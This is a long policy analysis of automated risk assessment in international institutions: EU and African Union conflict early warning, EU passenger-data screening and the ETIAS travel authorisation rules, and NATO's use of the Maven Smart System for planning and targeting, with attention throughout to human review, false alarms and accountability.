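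Developers and diplomats together preferred models that raise false alarms to models that underestimate risk, as the nuclear data centre did with NET-VISA. In early 2024 they were also developing a second model to forecast up to six months ahead for regions within countries, but the diplomatic service had not yet worked out how to use it.

Human judgement adds information that the index lacks, but the EU checks that judgement less carefully than it checks the index. Statisticians can score a model's forecasts, but analysts rarely have to state theirs in a form that can be scored. Bressan warns that the most persuasive person may then influence the assessment more than the evidence does.

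*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop survey in which most policymakers said they regularly used quantitative data, but few used AI. The policymakers attributed this to a lack of access and training, and to doubts about the data. One suggestion at the workshop was a chatbot, built on a language model, to explain the forecasts.

### The African Union: a system without a home

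The African Union's Continental Early Warning System has a firmer legal basis than most, because the protocol that created the Union's Peace and Security Council also established the system. But the structure that housed it disappeared when the Union merged its political and security departments, according to Amani Africa's *Briefing on the early warning system and its role in mapping risks* (2025).

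The Council's early warning briefings have since come from bodies that work on intelligence, police cooperation and counter-terrorism. Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa, argues that this narrows what the Council hears about. Fighting between communities gets little attention, although it has made up most of Africa's non-state conflicts in recent years.

The Council has asked more than once for a fully working system. Bebington reports in *ACCORD attends AU CEWS Strategic Assessment and Review Meeting* that officials and civil society groups met in Kigali in November 2025 for a review meant to lead to a redesign. Better forecasts would make little difference until the Union decides who should receive them and bring them to the Council.

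### Do warnings lead to action?

The evidence suggests that international organisations often don't act early to prevent conflict. Bressan cites research on EU spending before three crises. Outsiders warned of war in Georgia before 2008, but the EU expanded its prevention work there only after the fighting. It made no serious effort at prevention in Mali before the crisis of 2012, and in Burkina Faso its spending rose only from 2016, after the trouble had begun.

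Many people see this as a lack of political will. *Africa's atrocity prevention gap*, an opinion article in Graphic Online, argues that every major atrocity in Africa over the past decade "was predicted long before the killings began". Cost seems a poor reason not to act, since Schvitz and colleagues cite a study with the International Monetary Fund that found a dollar spent on prevention can save up to $103 later. Politicians also get little credit for prevention, because if it works, nobody can be sure there would have been a war.

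The opposing view is that holding back can be good political judgement. A forecast of deaths does not show what would prevent them, and an outside government may have no influence or may make things worse. The argument from past atrocities is also based only on warnings that came true. A fair assessment would include similar warnings that did not come true, and the Kenya–Somalia forecast suggests there could be many. The $103 is an upper figure, and the saving depends on spending the dollar in the right country.

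Both views fit parts of the EU's record. When managers leave ten countries off their list, they are weighing competing claims, which is their job. The EU's treatment of the countries they choose is harder to defend, because the organisation failed to carry out the political decision to act. EU delegations there must report on what they have done, but Bressan finds that they usually get no extra money and do not have to follow the recommendations.

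It is difficult to learn more about how these forecasts are used because the records are not public. The EU does not publish its list of priority countries, so outsiders cannot compare it with later spending. PRIO says it is "rarely made privy" to how governments and international organisations use VIEWS. A forecast that no named analyst has signed is also easy to ignore without explanation. Publishing each list after a few years, with the reasons for acting or not, would let outsiders tell whether inaction was a considered decision or neglect.

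### Tying money to a forecast

Bressan's remedy is to agree on the response in advance, as aid agencies do for floods and storms. The agencies set a threshold, commit the money, and release it when the forecast crosses the threshold.

In a pilot project, PRIO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) are trying to adapt this to food crises caused by conflict. The project aims to feed VIEWS forecasts automatically into the FAO's decision-making, "to the extent feasible", and to develop a conflict index that could trigger early funding. Such a trigger would be pre-delegated authority, like the Polish shoot-down order, but conditional on a prediction.

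Food aid is a sensible place to try letting conflict forecasts trigger funding. A false alarm would send money to a place that turned out to be calm, but without accusing any government or harming many people. A missed crisis would be worse, so FAO staff would still need the power to release funds when the forecast risk is low. A government or an armed group that knows what triggers the money might also change its behaviour, or what it reports, to get the money or to keep aid away, which is a problem that flood forecasters do not face.

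## Screening travellers to the EU

Software that screens travellers singles out individuals, whereas even a wrong conflict forecast applies to a whole country or district. Those individuals, or groups acting for them, can go to court. One such lawsuit led to the EU's most important ruling on automated screening, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in case C-817/19, on airline booking data.

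A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking. It can include contact details, the route, the payment method, luggage and travel companions. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national office, the Passenger Information Unit, for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. Member states can also include flights within the EU. Before each passenger arrives or departs, the unit's software checks the record for signs of terrorism or serious crime.

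A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. The judges called the scheme "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance. They upheld the screening, but only after interpreting the rules narrowly enough to fit the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

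### Lists of names and patterns of behaviour

The software can compare a record with databases of known people. The directive allows comparison with "relevant databases", which could have covered almost anything that police and intelligence agencies hold, but the judges limited the phrase to databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert. Units can use these only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel. The European Commission (2020) gives the example of a fugitive sentenced to six years in prison for drug offences. The unit had the booking at least 24 hours before the flight left, which gave the police time to prepare, and they arrested the fugitive on arrival.

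The software can also compare a record with preset criteria that describe suspicious journeys, which can find people who aren't on any list. The Commission's examples include a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, and luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. One country wrote criteria after arresting several drug smugglers, and the criteria led to a previously unknown passenger with 4 kg of heroin.

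A database match is right or wrong depending on whether the passenger is the person on the list. Meeting preset criteria, such as taking an unusual route or carrying too much luggage, is only grounds for suspicion, because many innocent people do the same.

The Court ruled that the criteria must not rely on race, religion, political opinions, health or similar characteristics. Even neutrally worded criteria are not allowed if they put people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Units can instead look at what people do when they prepare and make a journey. The Court also required the criteria to count facts in a passenger's favour, and units to review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches. Two years before the judgment, the Commission found that four member states had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into their own law.

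### Why the software may not rewrite its own rules

The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined". The judges concluded that this rules out machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. An earlier version of NET-VISA, the nuclear monitoring program, relearned many of its estimates every week from recent data. A Passenger Information Unit could not use software like that unless someone reviewed the changes.

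The judges also objected that AI can be opaque. If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, staff cannot properly review the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

It is unclear whether the bar covers a neural network that a unit trains on past cases, freezes, and has staff approve before use. The network no longer changes by itself, so it arguably counts as preset, but it is still just as opaque. The judgment does not deal with this case directly. The concern about opacity seems the better guide, because a frozen network can treat a passenger as unfairly as one that keeps learning. A written explanation from the network would help only if someone could show that it gave the true reason for the match.

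### How many matches are wrong

Staff must review every match individually before they pass it to the police or another authority. Each unit needs clear criteria for these reviews and must keep a record of each review. Staff must drop a match if it gives no reasonable suspicion or seems to result from discrimination. The police cannot base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's result takes priority.

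The Court made the scheme's suitability depend on this review because so many matches are wrong. It put the share of flagged people whom staff later cleared at five in six or more for 2018 and 2019. The European Commission's own percentages support this for 2018, but not quite for 2019:

- In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and staff passed on 0.04%, so they cleared about 84% of those flagged.
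- In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% and staff passed on 0.11%, so they cleared about 81%.

Over the two years together, staff cleared about four in five of the passengers the software flagged. In 2019, the software flagged 590 of every 100,000 passengers, and staff cleared 480 of them and passed on 110. Some of the 110 may also have been innocent, so the true share of wrong matches may be higher. The figures also leave out anyone dangerous whom the software missed.

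According to *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021), Germany's system often confuses people with similar names, partly because airline data often lacks a date of birth. It produced 78,179 technical matches in 2020, which staff had to check.

Austria's early results were much worse than the EU average. According to an official answer cited by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, Austria's unit received 7.6 million records from February to mid-May 2019 and had about 490 hits a day, but confirmed only 51 matches. The software flagged roughly the same share of records as in the EU as a whole, but Austrian staff confirmed one record in 150,000, while staff across the EU passed on about one passenger in 900. Such a large gap suggests that countries count different things as confirmed, so the EU average may combine figures that are not comparable.

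The Commission also defends the scheme with case studies such as the heroin arrest. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, replied that the Commission's thirteen cases could not show that the scheme was necessary in general, because their details had not been released. This is a good objection, because a successful arrest shows that the criteria can work, but not how often they do or whether ordinary police work would have found the same person.

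### How ETIAS will decide

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will extend automated screening to people who can visit the EU without a visa. They will have to apply online before they travel. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) defines an authorisation as a decision that there are no reasonable grounds to consider the visitor a security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021) connected ETIAS to other databases and changed some of the rules for decisions. Further amendments, part of a law on screening migrants at the EU's external borders, took effect in June 2026.

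Suppose an electrician in São Paulo plans a holiday in Lisbon. Brazilians need no visa, so the application would go as follows:

1. The electrician fills in a form with personal and passport details, address, education and occupation. It also asks about convictions for listed crimes in the past 15 years, or 25 years for terrorism.
2. The central system compares the form with EU databases and, if conditions allow, with Interpol's.
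3. It compares the form with a watchlist made for ETIAS.
4. It applies the screening rules, which look for combinations of traits that the EU associates with risk.
5. If there is no hit, the system approves the application automatically, and no official sees it.
6. If there is a hit, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit check whether it really concerns the electrician. Frontex, the EU's border agency, runs this unit. If the hit belongs to someone else and there are no others, the system approves the application after all.
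7. If the hit is correct or doubts remain, an officer in a member state's ETIAS National Unit approves or refuses the application.

The most important database is the Schengen Information System (SIS), in which European countries share alerts on people and objects. Other databases record overstays, refused visas, asylum applications and criminal convictions. Under the 2021 regulation, a partial match on some of the data is enough for a hit, and the Commission decides how close the match must be. If it allows loose matches, "Jon Smith" might produce a hit for "John Smyth". This technical setting will affect how many harmless people come under suspicion.

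ETIAS can use Interpol's databases only if the country that issued an alert learns nothing from the search. If the EU cannot guarantee this, ETIAS must start without the databases. Such data needs care because, according to *Travel intelligence* by the civil liberties group Statewatch, Turkish authorities have reported people's passports as lost or stolen to stop them travelling.

The watchlist covers people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes, and people the authorities have grounds to believe will commit them. The European Union's *ETIAS screening rules* allow an entry to consist of as little as a phone number, an email address or an IP address. Member states and Europol, the EU's police agency, add the entries, but they must use the SIS instead if the information meets its conditions. Statewatch points out that the watchlist is therefore for people against whom the evidence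 is too weak for an SIS alert. The Central Unit cannot dismiss a watchlist hit as mistaken identity, so every such hit goes to a national officer.

Before adding an entry, Europol or the member state must also estimate how it would affect the share of applications that need manual processing. This makes sense, because an entry with only a common surname could send thousands of applications to national officers. But it also lets workload influence who goes on the list.

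Some SIS alerts ask the police to watch a person discreetly. If the electrician were the subject of such an alert, the Central Unit would confirm their identity, and the system would notify the police contact office of the country that issued the alert. The national officer would not see the alert. ETIAS can therefore approve a traveller while helping the police to follow them.

### Approval without an officer, refusal with one

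The officer's freedom to decide depends on the type of hit. The table combines the 2018 rules on manual processing with the 2021 changes.

| Result of the automated check | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No hit | The system approves |
| Passport listed in the SIS as lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated | The officer must refuse |
| SIS alert banning the applicant from entry and stay | The officer must refuse |
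| SIS alert ordering the applicant to leave the EU | The officer must refuse if an entry ban has replaced the alert, and otherwise assesses the risk |
| Other database hit, such as a past overstay or a refused visa | The officer assesses the risk and decides |
| "Yes" to a background question, such as one on convictions | The officer assesses the risk and decides |
| Watchlist hit | The officer assesses the security risk and decides |
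| Match with a risk indicator in the screening rules | The officer must assess the applicant individually and may not decide automatically |

A machine can thus approve an application but cannot refuse one. Automatic approval is practical because most applicants are harmless and officers could not read every form. Leaving refusals to officers also protects applicants, who would suffer most directly from a wrong one. A person who is refused can appeal in the country that made the decision, although *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Karaiskou and Vavoula, examines the difficulties that algorithms create for such challenges. A wrong approval may also harm someone, but border guards can still stop the traveller on arrival.

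The strictest protection, in Article 26(6), covers applicants who match a risk indicator. The officer may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of such a hit. A match shows only that the applicant resembles a group, so someone has to consider the applicant's own case.

Under Article 26(3)(a), by contrast, the officer must refuse if the electrician is subject to an SIS entry ban, even if the ban seems unreasonable. The officer is formally in the loop but has no choice about the result. An official or a court in another country exercised human judgement earlier, when deciding on the ban.

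This is defensible because a shared border works only if countries respect each other's bans. If France had banned someone but a Portuguese officer could still approve their application, that person could fly to Lisbon and usually travel on to Paris without another passport check.

The drawback is that one country's mistake binds all the others. Statewatch describes the EU's databases as "strewn with errors and omissions", citing work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. If the French ban should have expired last year, the Portuguese officer can ask France to correct the record but cannot ignore the ban. Under the regulation, a country can still issue an authorisation valid only for its own territory. That might help someone with an urgent reason to visit Portugal, but it would not correct the record.

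The EU trusts other sources less than the SIS. Refusal is compulsory when a passport is listed as stolen in the SIS, but a listing only in Interpol's database leads to an assessment. This is probably because only participating European countries can enter SIS alerts, while governments across the world can report passports to Interpol, including some that want to stop their critics from travelling abroad.

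The rules also specify how officers should weigh some evidence. If an applicant has a recorded conviction but no entry ban, the officer must give particular consideration to the absence of a ban. The absence suggests that a country which knew about the crime did not think it serious enough to keep the person out.

An authorisation can be revoked after it is granted. When a country enters a new ban in the SIS, ETIAS checks whether the person has a valid authorisation. If so, it sends the file to that country's officers, who must revoke the authorisation. As with refusals, the machine finds the match and an officer makes the decision, which the law has already determined.

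### Why most alarms would be false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose that 30 million people apply to ETIAS in a year and 300 of them are real security risks. If the software flags 90% of the real risks and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 270 real risks and about 300,000 people who pose none. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how accurate software can be when it uses little more than people's age, job and address.

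The software would flag 270 of the 300 real risks. But 1% of the other 29,999,700 applicants is about 300,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is a real risk is therefore:

$$P(\text{risk} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{270}{270 + 299{,}997} \approx 0.0009$$

This is about one in 1,100. The remaining 30 real risks would receive automatic approval.

Better detection would hardly change the result, since finding all 300 would add only 30 correct flags. Fewer false alarms would help far more. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, or nine people in a million.

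The EU could afford to have officers check 300,000 people. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 75,000 hours a year, the work of about 45 full-time officers. Keeping the officers attentive would be harder, because one who approved everyone would be correct 99.9% of the time. On average, an officer would see one real risk every seven weeks, among more than a thousand harmless applicants, and would rarely learn afterwards whether a decision had been right.

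Suppose the officers are nevertheless very good, recognising 90% of the real risks that reach them and clearing 99% of the harmless people. They would refuse 243 real risks and about 3,000 harmless applicants, or about twelve harmless people for every dangerous one. Human review would have removed nearly all the false alarms, but most refusals would still be mistakes.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do. People worried mainly about a terrorist attack may gladly accept 3,000 cancelled trips to stop 243 dangerous people, while those more concerned about the 3,000 may ask whether the police would have found most of the 243 anyway. It also depends on who the 3,000 are. If they are scattered at random, each is unlucky, but if most of them come from a few places or ethnic groups, the system treats those groups unfairly.

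A much larger share of flags would be right if the software looked for a more common problem, such as overstaying. Suppose 1% of applicants, or 300,000 people, would overstay. With the same accuracy, the software would correctly flag 270,000 of them and wrongly flag 297,000 others, so nearly half of the flags would be right. Overstays are also easier to check, because the EU's new Entry/Exit System (EES) records when visitors arrive and leave. Officials can compare predictions with what happened and drop indicators that don't work. They have no similar record to show whether someone they refused would have carried out an attack.

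The case for risk indicators is therefore much stronger for overstaying than for terrorism, but the regulation applies the same screening rules to both. It would be useful for the EU to publish separate results for each, since good results on overstaying could otherwise hide very poor ones on security. The Central Unit will have to report false hits regularly to the Commission and eu-LISA, the agency that develops and runs the EU's border databases. Those reports will cover only travellers whom the system flagged, so they will not include any who posed a risk but were approved.

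### Nationality, address and race

The European Union defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The Commission first identifies specific risks, using statistics on groups of travellers and information from member states, and must review them at least every six months. The Central Unit then turns each risk into indicators, which combine some of these traits:

- age range, sex and nationality
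- country and city of residence
- level of education
- type of occupation

An indicator might pick out men aged 20 to 30 from a certain city who have no secondary education. The rules forbid indicators that use only sex or age, or that use information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion and many other characteristics.

The use of nationality and residence as indicators is disputed because the regulation expressly permits it, but both can reveal race indirectly. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that an advisory body, the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, gave both as examples of prohibited indicators. The board cited Detroit, where it said 80% of residents are African American. An indicator for people from Detroit would mainly affect Black travellers, even though the form does not ask about race.

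Supporters of the permitted list can reply that the EU already treats nationalities differently, requiring visas from some and not others. If visitors from one country really do overstay more often, ignoring this would mean checking more people from other countries to less effect. They can add that an indicator leads only to a review by an officer, who can approve the traveller.

But a country's average is weak evidence about one applicant, and the review is a burden that other applicants don't face. The passenger data judgment also strengthens the board's position, because the directive in that case had a similar list of forbidden characteristics and the judges held that the ban covered indirect discrimination. They relied partly on the Charter's general ban on discrimination, which also applies to ETIAS, although they were not ruling on ETIAS itself.

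The problem will be difficult to avoid in ETIAS. Airline bookings contain information about behaviour, such as an odd route or a late cash payment, and the judges favoured criteria based on such information. The traits available for ETIAS indicators describe who applicants are and where they live, but hardly anything they have done. Removing nationality and residence would leave only age, sex, education and occupation, which may be too little to predict anything.

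A sensible compromise would be to allow an indicator to use nationality or residence only if the Central Unit can show that this makes the indicator work better, and that the indicator does not fall mainly on one ethnic group. The unit already has to assess indicators before and after using them. The test for ethnic impact would be hard to carry out, however, because the system has no data on applicants' race, so staff would have to estimate it from places such as Detroit.

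The statistics can also reinforce themselves. One permitted source is an unusually high rate of ETIAS refusals in a group of travellers. If an indicator sends more people from one city to officers, officers will probably refuse more of them, and the higher refusal rate will then seem to justify the indicator. Peacekeepers have the same problem when they patrol where they have already recorded incidents. Overstay figures are safer because they don't depend on whom ETIAS flagged.

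The institutions that will use the indicators have the most influence over them. The Central Unit must consult a Screening Board with members from Frontex, Europol and each National Unit. The Guidance Board has members from data protection and fundamental rights bodies, but its recommendations are not binding, so it could not stop the Central Unit from using an indicator for Detroit that it had advised against.

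### Artificial intelligence and the Belgian case

The ETIAS screening rules do not need machine learning, since staff can write them as simple combinations of traits. But Statewatch reports that eu-LISA has announced ETIAS may use AI. It also cites an eu-LISA report according to which AI tools alone could process a decision that identifies someone as a risk, and quotes the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula, who warns that "all options are open".

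Of these options, a program that refused applicants because they matched a risk indicator would clearly break Article 26(6). Programs that suggested new indicators for staff to approve, or recognised different spellings of a name, would be easier to defend legally. The hardest option to judge is a program that gives each flagged applicant a risk score before an officer opens the file. The officer would still decide, but might rarely disagree with a high score, especially without knowing the reason for it.

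Statewatch argues that the passenger data judgment is an obstacle to using AI to identify risk criteria. The judges based their ban partly on the word "pre-determined", which is specific to the passenger data directive. But they also argued that people must be able to challenge a decision in court, and that argument applies equally to a refused visitor. The EU's AI Act may not provide protection soon, since it exempts databases already in operation by 2 August 2027 until at least the end of 2030.

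The Ligue des droits humains has challenged the Belgian law that implements ETIAS, and the Court of Justice must decide whether that law respects purpose limitation, the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specific and explicit purposes. Belgium defines a security risk broadly enough to include threats to public order and to a member state's international relations. Catherine Forget, the group's lawyer, who also represented it in the passenger data case, says the idea of risk is "very badly defined".

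The definition matters for the software as well as for the law. Officers can recognise a forged passport, but it is much less clear what makes a tourist a risk to international relations. If the term is vague, two officers could decide differently on the same person, and nobody could say whether the software had flagged the right people. A ruling against Belgium might force its officers to use a narrower definition, and could lead other countries to change theirs.

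In a March 2026 report cited by Statewatch, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system's data protection assessment would not be ready. It also complained of continuing legal uncertainty because the Commission had not issued guidance due in 2024.

### Postponed without a date

ETIAS was due to start in late 2026. In July, Klurman (2026), in *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again*, reported that the EU had moved the launch to 2027 without setting an exact date. On 12 August, Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll out of the ETIAS travel permit* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System and added that eu-LISA's management board would discuss a new plan in September.

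Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that ETIAS still had no launch date in mid-October. The official application site had not opened, but Frontex and a travel agents' association had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers.

The failures also affect the quality of future screening. The Entry/Exit System completed its rollout only in April 2026, and airports and airlines have asked for permission to suspend it when queues become too long. The risk indicators use the system's overstay statistics. If border guards do not register a visitor's departure, the visitor appears to have overstayed, and a group of travellers who left through a badly affected airport could look like a risk.

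## NATO's Maven system in allied headquarters

NATO has moved much faster with the Maven Smart System than the EU has with ETIAS. NATO bought the software, made by the American company Palantir, six months after setting out what it needed, and staff were using it in an exercise two months later. NATO's version serves Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Mons, Belgium.

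Two American programs are called Maven. The Pentagon started the first in 2017 to recognise objects in surveillance video. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* explains that the second, the Maven Smart System, is a 2021 spin-off that gathers data from many sources into one searchable database. NATO bought the spin-off, which can also detect objects.

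### From a satellite image to a strike

Suppose an ally is under attack, and a satellite photographs what may be a missile launcher in a wood behind enemy lines. Going by what NATO and Palantir have described, the software could handle the image like this:

| Step | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Puts the image on a map with reports from several allies | Each ally decides what to share |
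| Detect objects | Labels the vehicle as a probable launcher | An analyst can reject the label |
| Answer questions | Lists similar launchers seen nearby this week | Nobody, but an officer may rely on the answer |
| Draft plans | Proposes several responses and their likely effects | A commander chooses |
| Support targeting | Compares the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher | A commander approves or refuses the strike |

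Only the last two steps end in a commander's decision.

Most of the effort goes into combining data. By spring 2026 the NATO team had connected 15 existing systems to Maven, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). These systems describe the same things in different ways, so Maven uses a common scheme, called an ontology, in which a jet is an "air platform" with certain weapons. Maven also records where each piece of data came from and which programs changed it. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, says commanders can use this record to check the data behind a recommendation. Someone still has to read the record to find out, for example, that a photograph is three years old.

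Published figures suggest that detection can be unreliable. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures describe the American system, and image recognition has probably improved since, but NATO's announcements about its own version give no error rates. Detection errors also carry over into the next step. If an officer asks a language model how many launchers are in the district, the model may count everything the detector labelled as a launcher.

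NATO says the platform can run any AI model, including those of France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. David compares the planning function to a "Digital Staff Officer" that offers several courses of action and predicts their consequences. In David's account, the commander still decides, but the AI greatly shortens the time needed to decide well. A few planners could work without the software and compare their options with those it produces, to catch good options it leaves out.

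The best public description of how Maven is used for targeting covers the American version. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, then compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. NATO lists targeting among the uses of its version but has said little about the procedure. NATO's procedure would need at least one more step, because the aircraft belong to member states, whose own rules may forbid the mission.

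David says a human always stays in the loop for lethal force. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, put the aim differently in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, saying machines must talk "straight to another machine", with people involved only "when they have to". The two statements are compatible if machines only exchange data and a person approves every strike. But software that can send a target to a commander could also send it to a weapon that fires at machine speed. The commander's role therefore depends on NATO's rules, which the alliance can change without buying a new system.

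### From purchase to "full" capability

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's technology, completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) called the procurement one of the fastest in NATO's history. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reported that allies agreed to buy from Palantir alone, without a competition, and that SHAPE described the system as already proven in nine member countries. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise, which checks whether allied systems work together, but for technical reasons did not plan to test it formally there.

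Staff first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people attended training at the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO's largest headquarters exercises from Stavanger in Norway. According to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), David expected the autumn exercise, Steadfast Duel, to be the command's "first real test" of the software. About 7,000 people took part that October, with Maven as the main platform for coordinating the fighting.

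Another exercise, in May 2026, involved about 8,000 staff. The Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that nearly 550 people at the centre used Maven and every headquarters in Allied Command Operations was using it by then. By July, David put the total at more than 10,000 users, although this may include people who rarely log in.

Reports disagree about what stage the system has reached. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) reported full operating capability in June. But *Melting the frozen middle*, a Forces News article of 30 November about an AI wargame at Oxford Brookes University, said Maven had reached only "initial operating capability" earlier in the year.

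The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) dates this milestone to 22 June 2026. Four days later, NCIA confirmed by letter that the software met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff can use it in real missions as well as exercises.

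"Initial" is therefore out of date as a description of the software. But the word "technical", which several reports dropped, is important because NCIA confirmed only that it had delivered what the command ordered, not that staff use it well. The roll-out is also unfinished, as NATO expects to extend Maven beyond Allied Command Operations. David complains of a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather keep using PowerPoint.

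### Faster, but by how much?

NATO has published no measurement of the time Maven saves. NCIA (2025) said that Maven made data processing faster in Steadfast Duel, and the Joint Warfare Centre (2026) quotes an officer who says that automatic scripting of exercises greatly reduces the workload, but neither source gives a figure.

NATO describes Maven's use in scripting exercises in more detail than any other use. Planners of a large exercise have to invent hundreds of incidents, such as a cyberattack or a missing ship, and decide how the enemy reacts to each allied move. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) explains that Maven drafts the storyline and proposes enemy actions, which staff then edit. Scripting is a good place to start because a bad suggestion wastes time but hurts nobody. Maven's performance at scripting is weak evidence about targeting, where a mistake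 can kill people.

By May 2026, more than a year after the purchase, the training centres were still drawing up a plan to compare the old and new ways of working. They may measure how long it takes to write incidents, how quickly the enemy side responds and how much work the exercise staff have.

The head of the American agency for satellite imagery said one targeting team had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). That was one team in one exercise, and the agency's head gave no error rate. A useful NATO trial would give the same scenario to two teams, one with Maven and one without, and hide several schools and hospitals among the possible targets. It could then compare how fast each team worked and how many of these buildings each one noticed.

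### More targets, less time for each

During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) blames this partly on a shortage of trained staff, old software and the legal and political friction of an alliance. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal who advises the cloud company Oracle, wants NATO to handle more than ten times as many targets without hiring more people. For some targets, such as artillery, commanders would delegate authority in advance, and software could control an attack with no direct human involvement.

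The plan leaves people much less time for each target. A team with 100 working hours a day would have four hours for each of 25 targets, but only 24 minutes for each of 250. That could be enough if the software reliably did the other three and a half hours of work.

Hart's argument is strongest for weapons that are firing or about to move, because delay may lead to allied deaths. It is much weaker for buildings, which don't move, so staff can check them before a war and again before a strike. American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before.

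One of the buildings they hit that day, 28 February, was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The American forces used their own national Maven system, and this was not a NATO operation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. It summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Earlier sources, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people working with old data. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon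 release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

How much Maven contributed to the error is unsettled, but outdated information played a part in both accounts. A person who sees the same outdated information as the software is a poor safeguard against it. Semafor notes that newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

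More automation might help here. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. NATO could adopt this with little risk if the check could only delay or remove targets, never add them. The main danger would be that it falsely reassures staff, because a school missing from the map would pass the check.

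### Data that allies share with conditions

Allies often attach conditions to the intelligence they give NATO. In the past, NATO relied on staff to remember and follow them, for example by not forwarding an email. Maven can enforce the conditions automatically. Lubecke gives the example of an image that a country marks "not for targeting". A tag on the image keeps it out of the targeting part of the system, so that "you can't even make the mistake anymore". The NATO staff responsible for the data decide these rules.

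This improves on trust alone, and it may persuade cautious governments to share more. But it could also hide an image that would prevent a mistake. Suppose the tagged photograph shows that a school has opened next to the missile launcher. If the tag removes the photograph from targeting altogether, the officers planning the strike will not see the school.

A better rule would let staff use such images to call off a strike but not to choose a target. Allies would have to agree, and some might refuse because cancelling a strike could reveal what their satellites can see. Even telling the commander that a restricted image exists would help, because the commander would then know to ask its owner about it.

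Tags also do nothing about information that a country never shares, so the gaps in the alliance's common picture remain.

### What NATO's principles oblige anyone to do

In 2021 NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Maven's record of where data came from fits traceability well. Governability requires that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

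The principles require "clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction", but none requires a person to approve each strike. A commander who approves every target would meet both requirements, but arguably so would one who authorises a whole class of targets in advance and watches the system attack them.

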